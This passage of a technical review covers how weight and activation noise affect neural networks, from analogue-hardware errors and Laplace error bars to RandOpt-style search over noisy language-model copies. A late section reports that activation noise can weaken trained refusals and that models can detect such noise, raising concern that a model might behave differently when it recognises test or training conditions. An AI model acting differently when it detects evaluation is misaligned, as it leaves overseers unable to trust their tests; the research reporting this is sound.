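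The same experiments give some support to the argument about width. When Tsai and colleagues multiplied the weights, a wider version of ResNet-50 did slightly better than the ordinary one. When they added a similar positive amount to every weight, the wider version did much worse. At the smallest amount tested, its accuracy was 42.5%, compared with 61.6% for the ordinary one. Errors in the same direction grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so independent noise should harm wide networks less.

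Recomputing batchnorm statistics helps less when the noise averages to zero. In *Examining the Role and Limits of Batchnorm Optimization to Mitigate Diverse Hardware-noise*, Bhattacharjee, Moitra and colleagues (2023) simulated such noise in the memory cells holding a VGG16 network's weights. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 88.6% without noise. With recomputed statistics, accuracy was 87.8% at a noise level of 0.05 but only 77.9% at 0.15. Recomputing removes the fixed offset in each channel, but the rest of the disturbance differs from image to image, so two numbers per channel cannot remove it. Training γ and β for five more passes kept accuracy fairly high up to a noise level of about 0.15 to 0.2.

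Some systematic changes also remain after recomputing the statistics. Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, modelled memory cells that slowly lose charge, which changes small and large weights by different proportions. After 60 simulated days, the accuracy of a VGG-10 network was 59.6% with recomputed statistics alone, compared with a reference accuracy of 93.7%. It was 91.4% when they also adjusted the voltage to compensate for the average drift.

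### Why accuracy holds and then drops

Noise changes a classifier's answer only when it is larger than the gap between the top two logits. Suppose this gap is 4 and the noise on it has standard deviation s. The chance that the answer flips is 0.003% for s = 1, 2.3% for s = 2, 16% for s = 4 and 31% for s = 8. The first doubling of s raises the chance by about 2 percentage points, and the second raises it by nearly 14. Accuracy can therefore look stable while the average probabilities are moving. Accuracy eventually levels off near the level of random guessing, because few correct answers are left to lose.

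Depth can make accuracy drop more steeply as noise increases. By the formula for a plain chain, relative noise of 0.05 in each of 50 layers gives an error of 0.36 times the signal. Quadrupling the noise to 0.20 raises the error nearly sevenfold, to 2.5 times the signal. When the stored normalisation statistics are also far off, accuracy can collapse within a narrow range of σ, as it did for ResNet-101.

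Recent measurements on language models show both gradual and steep losses of accuracy. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) simulated the errors that occur when weights are written to a memory chip. The study added Gaussian noise with mean zero to the weights of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters, and averaged the model's accuracy over eight sets of questions and 32 random draws. The amount of noise on each weight depended on the weight's size and on the largest weight in its column, following a formula fitted to a real chip.

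| Noise magnitude | Average accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.17% | – |
| 1.0 | 61.05% | 2.12 |
| 1.5 | 58.45% | 4.72 |
| 2.5 | 49.74% | 13.43 |

The losses are close to 2.12 times the square of the magnitude, which would give 4.77 and 13.25 points in the last two rows. Over this range, the loss grows as the second-order formula would suggest, with no sudden jump. The square law must stop holding at higher noise, since accuracy cannot fall much below chance.

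The location of the noise mattered more than the number of noisy weights. OLMoE sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts, but every token passes through the attention layers. Chowdhury and colleagues found that noise in the attention layers alone, which hold 3.9% of the parameters, did more damage than noise in experts holding 81.5%.

Tasks that require a long answer can be more fragile. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, whose layers are 4,096 units wide, on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. In their simulations, they multiplied each weight by 1 + σZ, where Z is a standard normal number, and kept the noise fixed throughout a test. When they ran the model's main matrix multiplications on analogue chips with an effective σ of 0.15, slightly more than the relative noise in the width example, accuracy fell from 74.8%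 to 51.2%. They provisionally estimate that a σ of 0.03 would keep the relative loss within 2%.

One likely reason is that Llama chooses tokens one after another, and each wrong token affects all the later ones. If noise changes each of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.1%, about 90% of answers have no changed token. At 1% per token, only 37% do, although some changes are harmless. LLaDA-8B fills in masked text over several rounds and can leave uncertain tokens until later. Under the same noise, it fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. In a smaller model of this kind, Feng and colleagues forced a token choice at either round 0 or round 8. The rate of mismatches afterwards was 0.835 with the choice at round 0 and 0.265 with the choice at round 8.

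Accuracy follows a similar curve when noise is added to the signals inside a model. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) reports that accuracy was fairly stable at low noise, then fell steeply as noise increased and levelled off near chance. When the noise was 20% as large as the signal, accuracy was within 2–5% of its original level.

No single σ is safe for all networks, or even for one network throughout its training. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* measured the noise level at which a model's loss rose by a fixed amount. For relative noise, this critical σ mostly fell as training progressed and the model became more complex. For absolute noise, the pattern was less clear, probably because the weights changed in size during training.

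### What these faults look like in practice

A mean shift appears as a difference between the ensemble average and the base network's output on familiar inputs. Some difference will occur by chance because the average covers only M copies. If the spread is 0.2, the average of ten copies has a standard error of 0.06, so a difference of 0.1 could be due to chance. With 100 copies the standard error is 0.02, and the same difference is almost certainly a real shift. A network trained with the noise, like that of Yuan and colleagues, can adjust its weights to offset the shift, but a network that receives noise only after training cannot.

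A change in how often a noisy copy predicts each class is a sign that the noise has added a fixed offset to its outputs. Suppose a two-class network assigns half of a balanced test set to each class, and its margins follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 2. A copy whose noise adds 1 to every margin assigns 69% of the inputs to the first class. Another copy may favour the second class by as much, so the ensemble's class frequencies can look normal even when those of single copies are skewed. If nearly all the copies favour the same class, a mean shift is the more likely cause.

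A few damaged copies can also produce most of the spread. If nine copies give a class a probability of 0.90 and the tenth gives it 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.25, but without the tenth copy it is zero. The tenth copy may have exposed a real weakness, or it may do badly on every input because its particular noise damaged an important layer. The second explanation is more likely as σ approaches the steep part of the accuracy curve, where a slightly worse draw lowers accuracy much more. In the charge-loss simulations of Brazzini and colleagues, VGG-10's accuracy with recomputed statistics varied between draws by 0.2 points after 10 days, when it was still 91.3%, and by 1.3 points after 60 days.

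## Why identical functions can receive different error bars

The spread of the perturbed copies' outputs depends partly on how a network's weights represent its function. Two networks that give the same output for every input can have very different spreads under the same noise.

### Two sets of weights for one function

Consider a network with one input, one hidden ReLU unit and two weights:

f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₂x)

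The weights (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) compute the same function. Both give an output of x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so at x = 1 both give 1. Now add independent noise with σ = 0.1 to each weight. At x = 1, the output changes by approximately

w₂ · (noise on w₁) + w₁ · (noise on w₂)

because each weight multiplies the other. The variances of independent terms add up, which gives

spread ≈ σ · √(w₁² + w₂²)

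- for (1, 1): 0.1 × √2 = 0.14
- for (0.1, 10): 0.1 × √100.01 = 1.00

The approximation leaves out the product of the two noise values, which has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

If the spread is an error bar, the first network's answer is accurate to about 14% and the second's is almost worthless. But the two networks make the same errors on every input, so at least one of the error bars must be wrong.

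A change of weights that leaves the function the same is called a reparameterisation. This one works because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, so multiplying w₂ by c and dividing w₁ by c doesn't change the output. The spread becomes σ√(w₁²/c² + c²w₂²), which can take any value from 0.14 upwards. In a larger network, every hidden ReLU unit has its own factor c, so a layer of 512 units has 512 factors that can vary without affecting the function.

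Choosing σ on validation data, as PEP does, would solve the problem for a single unit. The weights (0.1, 10) would simply get a σ of 0.014. But one σ cannot correct many units with different scales. Suppose a second unit responds only to negative inputs:

f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(w₂x) + w₃ · ReLU(−w₄x)

With all four weights at 1, the spread is 0.14 at both x = 1 and x = −1. Rescaling the second pair to (0.1, 10) raises it to 1.00 at x = −1 only, while rescaling the first pair instead raises it at x = 1 only. Even a ranking of inputs by spread can therefore be an artefact of how the weights are scaled.

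Relative noise avoids this problem, because a level of 10% gives a spread of 0.14 for every value of c. But some other reparameterisations still change the spread. If two hidden units always produce the same signal, outgoing weights of 1 and 1 have the same effect as 3 and −1. When that signal is 1, relative noise of 10% on these weights gives a spread of 0.14 for the first pair and 0.32 for the second.

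Trained networks are usually less lopsided than (0.1, 10). Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is 2 for (1, 1) and about 100 for (0.1, 10), so it pushes each unit towards balanced weights.

### Directions that the training data leave free

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) starts with the same two-weight network to explain a wider failure of Gaussian weight noise. The paper groups the possible weight changes by their effect on the training predictions.

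Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights, with one row for each output of each training example and one column for each weight. A small change v in the weights changes the training predictions by Jv to first order. If Jv = 0, the predictions stay the same to first order, and v is a free direction. Directions perpendicular to all the free ones are constrained, because moving along them changes at least one training prediction.

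For the weights (1, 1) and a training input of x = 1, raising both weights together is the constrained direction. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same small amount is the free direction, because the effects cancel. A network with a million weights, trained on 10,000 examples with ten outputs each, has at least 900,000 free directions.

Some free directions are reparameterisations, which leave the predictions unchanged on every input, so they should add nothing to an error bar. Others preserve the predictions on the training data but change them elsewhere. These lead to different functions that fit the data equally well, so they are a proper source of epistemic uncertainty.

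Gaussian noise moves the weights in straight lines, but the weight settings that compute the same function usually lie on a curved surface. In the two-weight network, they lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The free direction is tangent to this curve at (1, 1), so moving along it leaves the curve.

### Why Laplace samples can miss the training data

Because the Laplace approximation matches its noise to the curvature of the loss, one might expect the copies to keep fitting the training data. But they can fail badly:

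1. A free direction has zero curvature in the GGN, the usual curvature matrix, so only the prior precision α limits the noise there. The standard deviation is 1/√α.
2. Each copy takes a step of roughly this size in every free direction. With 40,000 free directions and α = 1, the combined step has a length of about √40,000 = 200.
3. The training predictions stay the same only for very small steps. Over a longer step, the network's non-linearity matters and the predictions change.

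Suppose the two-weight network has 100 training examples with x = 1, answers that average 1.01, measurement noise of variance 1 and a prior precision of 1. Training can then settle at (1, 1). The curvature is 200 in the constrained direction and 0 in the free one, so the standard deviations are 1/√201 ≈ 0.07 and 1. A step of length t in the free direction changes the output at x = 1 to

(1 + t/√2) · (1 − t/√2) = 1 − t²/2

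A typical step of t = 1 therefore halves the output on an input that appears 100 times in the training data. Over many copies, the output averages about 0.57, which is a large mean shift. The spread is also about 0.57, but the 100 measurements justify an error bar of only about 0.10.

Researchers call this failure underfitting. The usual procedure, called sampled Laplace, is to draw weights and run the resulting networks. Raising the prior precision reduces the underfitting, but Roy and colleagues note that it also shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost zero.

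They tested their explanation on a small network fitted to a sine curve. They drew noise from the free and the constrained directions separately, and found that the excessive spread on the training data came from the free directions.

Roy and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and computed the GGN from different-sized subsets of the training data. Using more examples leaves fewer free directions. As the number of examples grew, the sampled networks classified the training data more accurately, as the explanation predicts. But extra examples also narrow the noise in the constrained directions, so less noise overall could explain part of the improvement. The sine-curve experiment is more direct evidence because it separates the two groups of directions.

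### Predicting with a linearised network

Linearised Laplace draws the weights from the same Gaussian but replaces the network with its first-order expansion when making predictions:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w₀) + J(x) · (w − w₀)

Here J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs for input x. For the two-weight network at x = 1, the formula gives w₁ + w₂ − 1. A step in the free direction raises one weight as much as it lowers the other, so the output stays at exactly 1 however long the step. The spread falls from 0.57 to the correct value, √(2/201) ≈ 0.10.

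The linearised network is cruder than the original but gives better error bars, because the GGN already treats the outputs as linear in the weights. The GGN assigns wide noise to the free directions on the assumption that steps there don't worsen the fit to the training data, which holds for the linearised network. On a new input, the same steps usually do change the output, so the error bar can still grow away from the data.

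Linearisation also has drawbacks. It describes how the outputs respond to very small weight changes, which may be a poor guide to the other functions that fit the data. It removes the mean shift in the logits only because it leaves out the curvature that causes the shift. It also requires computing derivatives for every new input. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the full covariance of the logits requires 1,000 rows of derivatives per image.

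The benefit also depends on the covariance matrix. Roy and colleagues observed that linearisation helped less with diagonal and other simplified covariances, whose free directions do not match those of J. The exact covariance requires a lot of computation for a large network.

Adding noise to only the last layer needs no linearisation, which may be one reason it worked better for Daxberger and colleagues than adding noise to all the weights.

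### A random walk that follows the function

Roy and colleagues also developed a sampler that keeps the original network for predictions. Their method, Laplace diffusion, replaces the single long step with a random walk:

1. Start at the trained weights w₀.
2. Compute the main constrained directions at the current weights, which are the GGN's leading eigenvectors.
3. Take a short random step within those directions, with smaller movements where the curvature is higher.
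4. Recompute the directions at the new weights and repeat. After the last step, use the network as one perturbed copy.

Recomputing the directions lets the walk bend with the curved surfaces in weight space. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking just one step.

Roy and colleagues also prove a theorem about a different walk, one that moves only among weight settings with the same training predictions, so the spread on the training data is zero. On a new input, the theorem guarantees a positive spread if some of those settings give a different prediction. It does not determine how large the spread will be or whether it will match the actual error.

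They compared the methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on test images, followed by the NLL:

| Training data | Base network | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% / 0.042 | 15.7% / 3.669 | 93.0% / 0.295 | 98.6% / 0.040 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% / 0.279 | 9.8% / 4.507 | 86.2% / 0.423 | 90.6% / 0.275 |
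| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% / 0.333 | 71.7% / 0.997 | 86.3% / 0.614 | 88.9% / 0.403 |

Sampled Laplace performed at chance on Fashion-MNIST. Linearisation restored most of the accuracy, and diffusion restored more. The comparison may understate linearised Laplace's performance, because Roy and colleagues tuned the prior precision for sampled Laplace and used the same value for all three methods.

However, diffusion did not clearly improve on the base network. Averaged over eight tests of out-of-distribution detection, its AUROC was 0.804, compared with 0.808 for the base network, 0.697 for linearised Laplace and 0.539 for sampled Laplace. The experiment shows that the diffusion sampler avoids the damage caused by ordinary Laplace noise, but not that its error bars add useful information.

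One possible reason is that Laplace diffusion leaves out the free directions altogether. This excludes the harmless reparameterisations, but also the functions that fit the training data and differ on other inputs.

The experiments also depart from the theory, which assumes more weights than training outputs. The MNIST network had 44,000 weights but 600,000 training outputs, ten for each of the 60,000 images. In practice, the sampler treated directions with little curvature as free.

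Each copy needs new eigenvectors at every step, so 20 copies with 20 steps each need almost 400 decompositions, whereas ordinary Laplace needs one. Storing 2,000 directions takes about 350 MB for the MNIST network and would take about 200 GB for ResNet-50.

### Using only the free directions

Three members of the same team, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), then tried the opposite approach in *Bayes without Underfitting*. They remove the constrained directions from the noise and keep the free ones. With a linearised network, every copy then gives exactly the base network's predictions on the training data, so the copies' predictions can differ only on other inputs.

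Miani and colleagues split the training data into small batches, because computing the free directions for the whole set at once would require an enormous matrix. They take a random weight change, remove the part that affects the first batch, then the part that affects the second, and so on. Correcting for one batch can partly undo the correction for another, so they go through the data repeatedly until little remains to remove. Each pass takes about as much computation as one pass of training.

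On CIFAR-10, the method had the same accuracy (89.4%) and NLL (0.422) as the base network. Across ten tests of out-of-distribution detection, the average AUROC rose from 0.843 to 0.890. Most of the gain came from the network trained on clothing, where the average rose from 0.722 to 0.857. In the other seven tests, the gain was at most 0.02.

The advantage over linearised Laplace may be small. In a test on photographs of faces, the training data excluded bald people. The new method detected them with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for linearised Laplace and 0.71 for an ensemble of separately trained networks.

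For networks with many outputs, Miani and colleagues use a version that takes less computation and preserves only the loss on each training example, again to first order. On an ImageNet classifier with 28 million weights, it reduced the ECE from 13.6% to 10.7%, but also reduced accuracy from 72.6% to 71.6%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the NLL from 0.422 to 2.643, so preserving the loss to first order does little to stop larger weight changes from harming predictions.

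Allowing no spread on the training data also assumes that the training answers are almost noise-free. This may be reasonable for clearly labelled photographs, but Miani and colleagues leave noisy data an open problem. In the two-weight example, their method would give an error bar of zero at x = 1, although 100 noisy measurements leave an uncertainty of about 0.10.

### Putting the weights on a standard scale

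Linearisation and the removal of constrained directions protect the fit to the training data, but identical functions can still receive different error bars on new inputs. Suppose the training data for the network with two hidden units contains only positive inputs. The second pair of weights then lies entirely in free directions, and the linearised spread at x = −1 is √(w₃² + w₄²)/√α. With α = 1, the spread is 1.4 for the weights (1, 1) and 10 for (0.1, 10), although both pairs give the same function.

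*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows that choosing the prior precision by marginal likelihood does not solve this problem, because the chosen value also depends on the scale of the weights. For the original two-weight network with 100 examples at x = 1, the paper's formula gives a prior precision of 0.50 for weights (1, 1) and 0.01 for weights (0.1, 10).

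One experiment used 20 versions of a Fashion-MNIST classifier, made by randomly rescaling its hidden units. All 20 computed the same function, but when linearised Laplace was applied to each, the chosen prior precisions differed by up to a factor of four, and the predicted probability of a class for the same image differed by up to 0.26.

The proposed remedy is to rescale every hidden unit to a standard form before fitting the noise. In one such form, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same overall size, so (0.1, 10) becomes (1, 1). This removed the differences between the 20 versions, apart from rounding errors.

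Random rescaling probably exaggerates the variation users would see in practice. When Pal and Rai retrained the classifier from scratch, the logarithm of the chosen prior precision had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.356 under random rescaling. Still, training may consistently produce weights with a poor scale. For three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the noise from a Laplace approximation made the networks badly underconfident at their original scale. Putting the weights on the standard scale lowered the average ECE from 24.8% to 13.0%, with almost no change in accuracy.

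The remedy does not cover networks with normalisation layers, which include most modern image classifiers and language models. These networks can be reparameterised differently, because recomputed batch-normalisation statistics cancel any uniform rescaling of a layer's weights. If the weights are ten times larger, noise with a fixed σ has only a tenth of the effect. A given σ can therefore disturb different layers by very different amounts. Antorán Cabiscol addresses this for linearised Laplace with priors designed for normalised networks, including one that gives each layer its own prior precision.

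## Changes in what language models can do and how they behave

Two copies of a language model with slightly different weights can write different solutions to the same problem, and one may be right where the other is wrong. Noise can therefore change a model's score on a whole task, even if it barely changes most token probabilities.

### Random copies that beat the base model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used weight noise to improve language models without any training steps. They call their procedure RandOpt:

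1. Make 5,000 perturbed copies by adding Gaussian noise to every weight, with σ equal to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Run each copy on 200 examples of the task and record its score.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. Have all 50 copies answer each new question, and take the most common answer.

They tested six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks. Countdown asks for a sum that combines given numbers to reach a target. GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench contain maths problems of increasing difficulty. MBPP asks for short programs, ROCStories for the right order of five shuffled sentences, and USPTO for the type of a chemical reaction. The score rose in all 42 combinations of model and task. The table gives the accuracy of the base model and of RandOpt for four of the models:

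| Task | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.1% / 8.4% | 10.0% / 58.4% | 64.8% / 85.0% | 10.8% / 63.6% |
| GSM8K | 39.9% / 54.1% | 79.8% / 87.1% | 82.9% / 89.5% | 79.8% / 86.7% |
| MATH-500 | 19.8% / 35.3% | 58.6% / 68.7% | 60.6% / 73.7% | 47.0% / 59.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.2% / 15.8% | 24.5% / 39.2% | 28.7% / 35.4% | 19.2% / 32.1% |
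| MBPP | 30.9% / 46.2% | 69.5% / 75.9% | 65.9% / 75.1% | 56.4% / 65.2% |
| ROCStories | 22.0% / 32.2% | 54.7% / 56.5% | 64.0% / 64.5% | 51.8% / 59.0% |
| USPTO | 29.9% / 32.2% | 38.5% / 42.3% | 27.2% / 43.0% | 19.5% / 41.0% |

With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat three established ways of training a model on a task. The comparison favors RandOpt, because it uses 50 answers per question while most of the trained models gave one. On Countdown, voting over 50 answers raised the scores of the trained versions of OLMo to about 79%.

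Some of the improvement came from better formatting. Gan and Isola broke down the GSM8K result for the 3B Qwen model, whose answers count only if they follow a particular marker. On 19.0% of the questions, the base model had the right answer in the wrong format, and RandOpt corrected the format. On another 12.3%, RandOpt corrected the answer itself. It wrongly answered 0.7% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly.

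Gan and Isola explain the gains geometrically. They argue that a large pretrained model sits in a "thicket" of task experts, so dense that random noise often hits one. They define the density as the probability that noise raises the score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(w₀ + σε) ≥ s(w₀) + m]

In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of noisy copies that at least matched the base model rose with model size. In a test of 500 copies per model at σ = 0.005, this share rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

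They also argue that the copies are specialists. They ranked 500 copies of each model on each of the seven tasks and computed 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings, which is 0 if every task ranks the copies identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. This number also grew with model size. But unrelated rankings are weak evidence of specialisation, because they would also occur if every copy were equally capable and the small differences in score were luck. Larger models may tolerate the noise better, which would leave luck as the main cause of the differences in score.

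### The same effect in a small network

Gan and Isola looked for the cause in a much simpler setting, a small network that continues curves. It receives a stretch of a curve, predicts the next value, adds that value to its input and carries on. They made 1,000 copies with σ = 0.002 and had each one continue a straight line. The outcome depended on the training:

- Without training, the noise hardly changed the predicted curve, and no copy came close to the line. Gan and Isola call this the needle-in-a-haystack regime.
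- After training on lines, sine waves, square waves and several other shapes, the copies continued the line in many different ways, and a few followed it well. This is the thicket regime.
- After training on lines alone, the base network was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it. This is the plateau regime.

In the thicket regime, the copies' disagreement reflects a real ambiguity. A short stretch of curve could belong to more than one kind of shape, and the copies spread over the possibilities. But using the spread as an error bar can be misleading, because copies can nearly agree whether or not their predictions are right. Copies of the network trained on lines nearly agree and are correct, while copies of the untrained network nearly agree only because noise of σ = 0.002 is too small to move its output.

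### Random biases on a frozen model

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* reproduces the gains but challenges the geometric explanation. On Countdown with OLMo, adding noise to a single block of layers recovered much of the improvement. Adding noise to one component of the first block recovered at least 85% of the improvement.

The paper then removes the weight noise. Each "copy" is the unchanged base model with Gaussian noise added to its logits, which acts much like a sampling temperature for nearly tied tokens. But each copy adds its own fixed random number to each token's logit, the same at every step and for every question, and always picks the token with the highest total. One copy might slightly favour "so" and another "therefore". Where two tokens are nearly tied, that can be enough to change how the solution continues. The selection and the vote work as in RandOpt.

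In a comparison that followed the original procedure, with 5,000 copies per method, the logit bias and weight noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The logit bias did better on three combinations involving maths tasks and worse on three involving other tasks. In other tests, which allowed longer answers on some tasks, it did better than weight noise on 13 of 15 combinations of model and maths task. OLMo's accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.3% without noise, 74.7% with weight noise and 81.3% with the logit bias.

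A fixed list of token preferences contains no knowledge of chemistry or arithmetic, so if it produces the same gains, they do not require a copy of the model whose weights have acquired a skill.

A strong model doesn't need even the logit bias. When the paper sampled 50 answers from the unmodified OLMo at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common one (plain voting), accuracy on Countdown was 92.0%, compared with 91.8% for weight noise. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for plain voting with this model, which made weight noise look much more important. Different sampling settings could explain the gap. Weaker models did benefit from selection. For the 1.5B Qwen model, accuracy on Countdown was 24.9% with plain voting, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with the logit bias.

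### The first-order argument

The paper also gives a reason why weight noise and logit noise should act alike. For small σ, the first-order expansion behind linearised Laplace gives

ℓ(w₀ + σε) ≈ ℓ(w₀) + σJε

where J again stands for the derivatives. Wherever the noise enters the network, its main effect is to add something to the logits. To check this, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* looked at the positions in a text where weight noise changed OLMo's top token, and counted how often the formula predicted the same new token. The agreement was 89.7% at σ = 0.001, 75.9% at 0.002, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006.

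I think this argument is weaker than the experiment with the frozen model. Fine-tuning also changes a model's answers through its logits, so the formula alone doesn't rule out that a noisy copy has a useful skill. J also depends on the input, so weight noise, unlike a fixed bias, can shift the logits for different questions in different directions. The formula also becomes inaccurate at σ = 0.005, the scale at which Gan and Isola measured the density of experts.

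The paper does not claim that the region around the trained weights lacks useful structure. Its language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, while the density was highest at 32 billion. It also does not address the small curve network, where single copies followed the line without a vote.

If weight noise mostly changes the model's choice between tokens that were nearly tied, then, as with the classifiers, disagreement among the noisy copies adds little to an error estimate based on the base model's own confidence.

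### A replication on 18 models

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the search on 18 language models from seven families. They made 300 copies of each model, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of examples, and tested those 20 on another set. On GSM8K, some of the kept copies still beat the base model for 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of them did. This is hard to reconcile with a dense thicket, although a search of 300 copies is less likely to find improvements than a search of 5,000.

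Their own explanation is that the base model already has the ability and needs only a push to use it. As evidence, they trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's internal signals, identically for every input. This raised average accuracy over 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%. A low-rank adapter, which can respond differently to each input, reached 74.5%.

Weight noise could supply such a push by accident, since part of its disturbance is the same for every input. A random push should succeed more often when many different pushes work. Gröger and colleagues tested this on nine behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the last word of the input. They rescaled and rotated each trained vector to measure how much it could change before losing half its effect. The random search found a copy of the model that improved the behaviour 17% of the time in the quarter of cases where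 the vector could change most, and never in the quarter where it could change least.

These findings support the main point of the reinterpretation, since they suggest that noise brings out abilities the base model already has. They do not settle whether the push has to happen inside the network, because Gröger and colleagues applied their vectors to the layers and did not test a bias on the logits.

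Random vectors also have clear limits. In another experiment, on an earlier OLMo model, trained vectors made the model answer in 38 to 41 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while random vectors of the same size produced none of them.

### Selected copies and unselected copies

The gains in *Neural Thickets* do not apply to error estimates or PEP, because RandOpt keeps only the best 1% of its noisy copies. An error estimate uses every copy drawn, and PEP has no selection step beyond choosing σ.

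*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* separates the effect of selecting copies of OLMo from the effect of voting among them on Countdown. On 200 new problems, the base model scored 67.7%, randomly chosen copies averaged 69.4%, and selected copies averaged 69.7%. Selection therefore added an average of 0.3 points per copy, but a vote among 50 selected copies reached about 91% on the full test.

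Voting among noisy copies of a model can raise accuracy without improving any single copy. Suppose each copy gets a problem right with probability 0.4, and no particular wrong answer has a probability above 0.1. Any one copy will probably fail, but the right answer will almost always win a vote among 50. If the copies' most likely answer is wrong, however, voting makes that error more likely.

Selection scores can be misleading. The best single copy beat the base model by 11 points on the 200 examples used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on the test set. Luck explains most of that difference. The best of several thousand draws from a bell curve lies about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. In the paper's experiments adding noise to single weight matrices in OLMo, the copies' scores typically had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points. Choosing the highest score would give an apparent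 gain of 7 to 10 points even if all the copies were equally good.

The noise in the selected copies pointed in unrelated directions. Averaging the copies' weights produced a model that scored 68.4% on Countdown, close to the base model's 66.6% in that test.

Unselected copies of the 7B model were about as accurate as the base model, so their disagreement was not a sign of general damage. But none of the 500 copies of the 0.5B Qwen model matched its base model on GSM8K, so disagreement among such copies would partly reflect the harm done by the noise.

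Discarding the worst copies before computing the spread is also a form of selection. The remaining copies have all done well on the same examples, so they may agree more than a fair sample would, and the error bar would be too small. Selection requires each copy to keep the same noise from one question to the next. If the user redraws the noise for every question, a high score doesn't help predict how well the next draw will do.

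### Refusals and the detection of noise

Noise can change a language model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with task scores. Researchers have found that adding noise inside a language model can make the model less likely to refuse requests it was trained to refuse.

Models can also detect noise in their activations (their internal signals). Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They put two sentences in a prompt, disturbed the model's activations at one of them, and asked the model which one. Every model reached about 80% accuracy or more once the noise was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

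Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether models could locate the noise because it drew them towards the disturbed sentence whatever the question. They asked simple questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. Each model had a range of noise strengths at which it could locate the noise and still answer at least 95% of these questions correctly.

The models could also detect noise without a second sentence for comparison. When asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, they answered yes for at most 12.6% of undisturbed sentences. At the strongest Gaussian noise in each model's range, most models answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. An OLMo model could already locate noise before any fine-tuning.

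Fornasiere and colleagues are concerned that a model might recognise dropout as a sign of training and behave differently without it. The same concern would apply to tests that add noise to the weights, because the model's behaviour under noise might not represent its normal behaviour.

The refusal and detection experiments both added noise to the activations, not the weights. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the activations for only one sentence of the prompt. Weight noise affects every token a perturbed copy processes, so the copy has no clean text to compare with, which could make the noise harder to detect.

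Weight noise always disturbs the activations too, so if activation noise of a certain size weakens refusals, weight noise that causes a similar disturbance could plausibly do the same. It might even have a larger effect, because part of the disturbance is the same at every token and does not cancel out over a long text, as independent noise on each token tends to. However, the strengths of the two kinds of noise are not directly comparable, and a σ that does not weaken one model's refusals may weaken another's.

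### What an average score can hide

A copy that gains six points in arithmetic and loses six in chemistry has the same average as the base model. Choosing σ by the overall loss does not prevent such trade-offs. Gan and Isola point out that the pretraining loss combines many tasks, so it can be nearly flat where scores on individual tasks vary steeply.

Even a higher score on one task can hide a loss. On USPTO, always naming the most common type of reaction gives an accuracy of 31.9%. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, the 1.5B Qwen model scored 6.3% without noise and exactly 31.9% with the selected noisy copies, so the apparent gain of more than 25 points could be achieved without any knowledge of chemistry. With OLMo, the logit bias had higher accuracy than weight noise (42.7% against 39.4%) but lower balanced accuracy, which gives every reaction type equal weight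 (26.7% against 29.7%).

Noise can raise or lower a model's score by changing how it formats its answers, such as whether it puts them in the right place. These changes can be mistaken for better reasoning or a loss of ability.

Losses are hardest to notice in behaviour that the validation set doesn't test. A set of 200 maths problems contains nothing a model should refuse, so a copy that no longer refuses anything can still get a perfect score. A random sample of real requests would help only a little. If one request in 1,000 should be refused, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. Majority voting can also hide the problem. If two copies in ten stop refusing, the ensemble still refuses, and the fault appears only when someone reads each copy's answers.

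## Keeping the original predictions and checking that they were kept

The simplest safeguard is to take every answer from the base network and use the perturbed copies only to estimate the error. Lee and Har did this with their robot, which always carried out the base network's plan. With M perturbed copies, this takes M + 1 runs per input instead of M.

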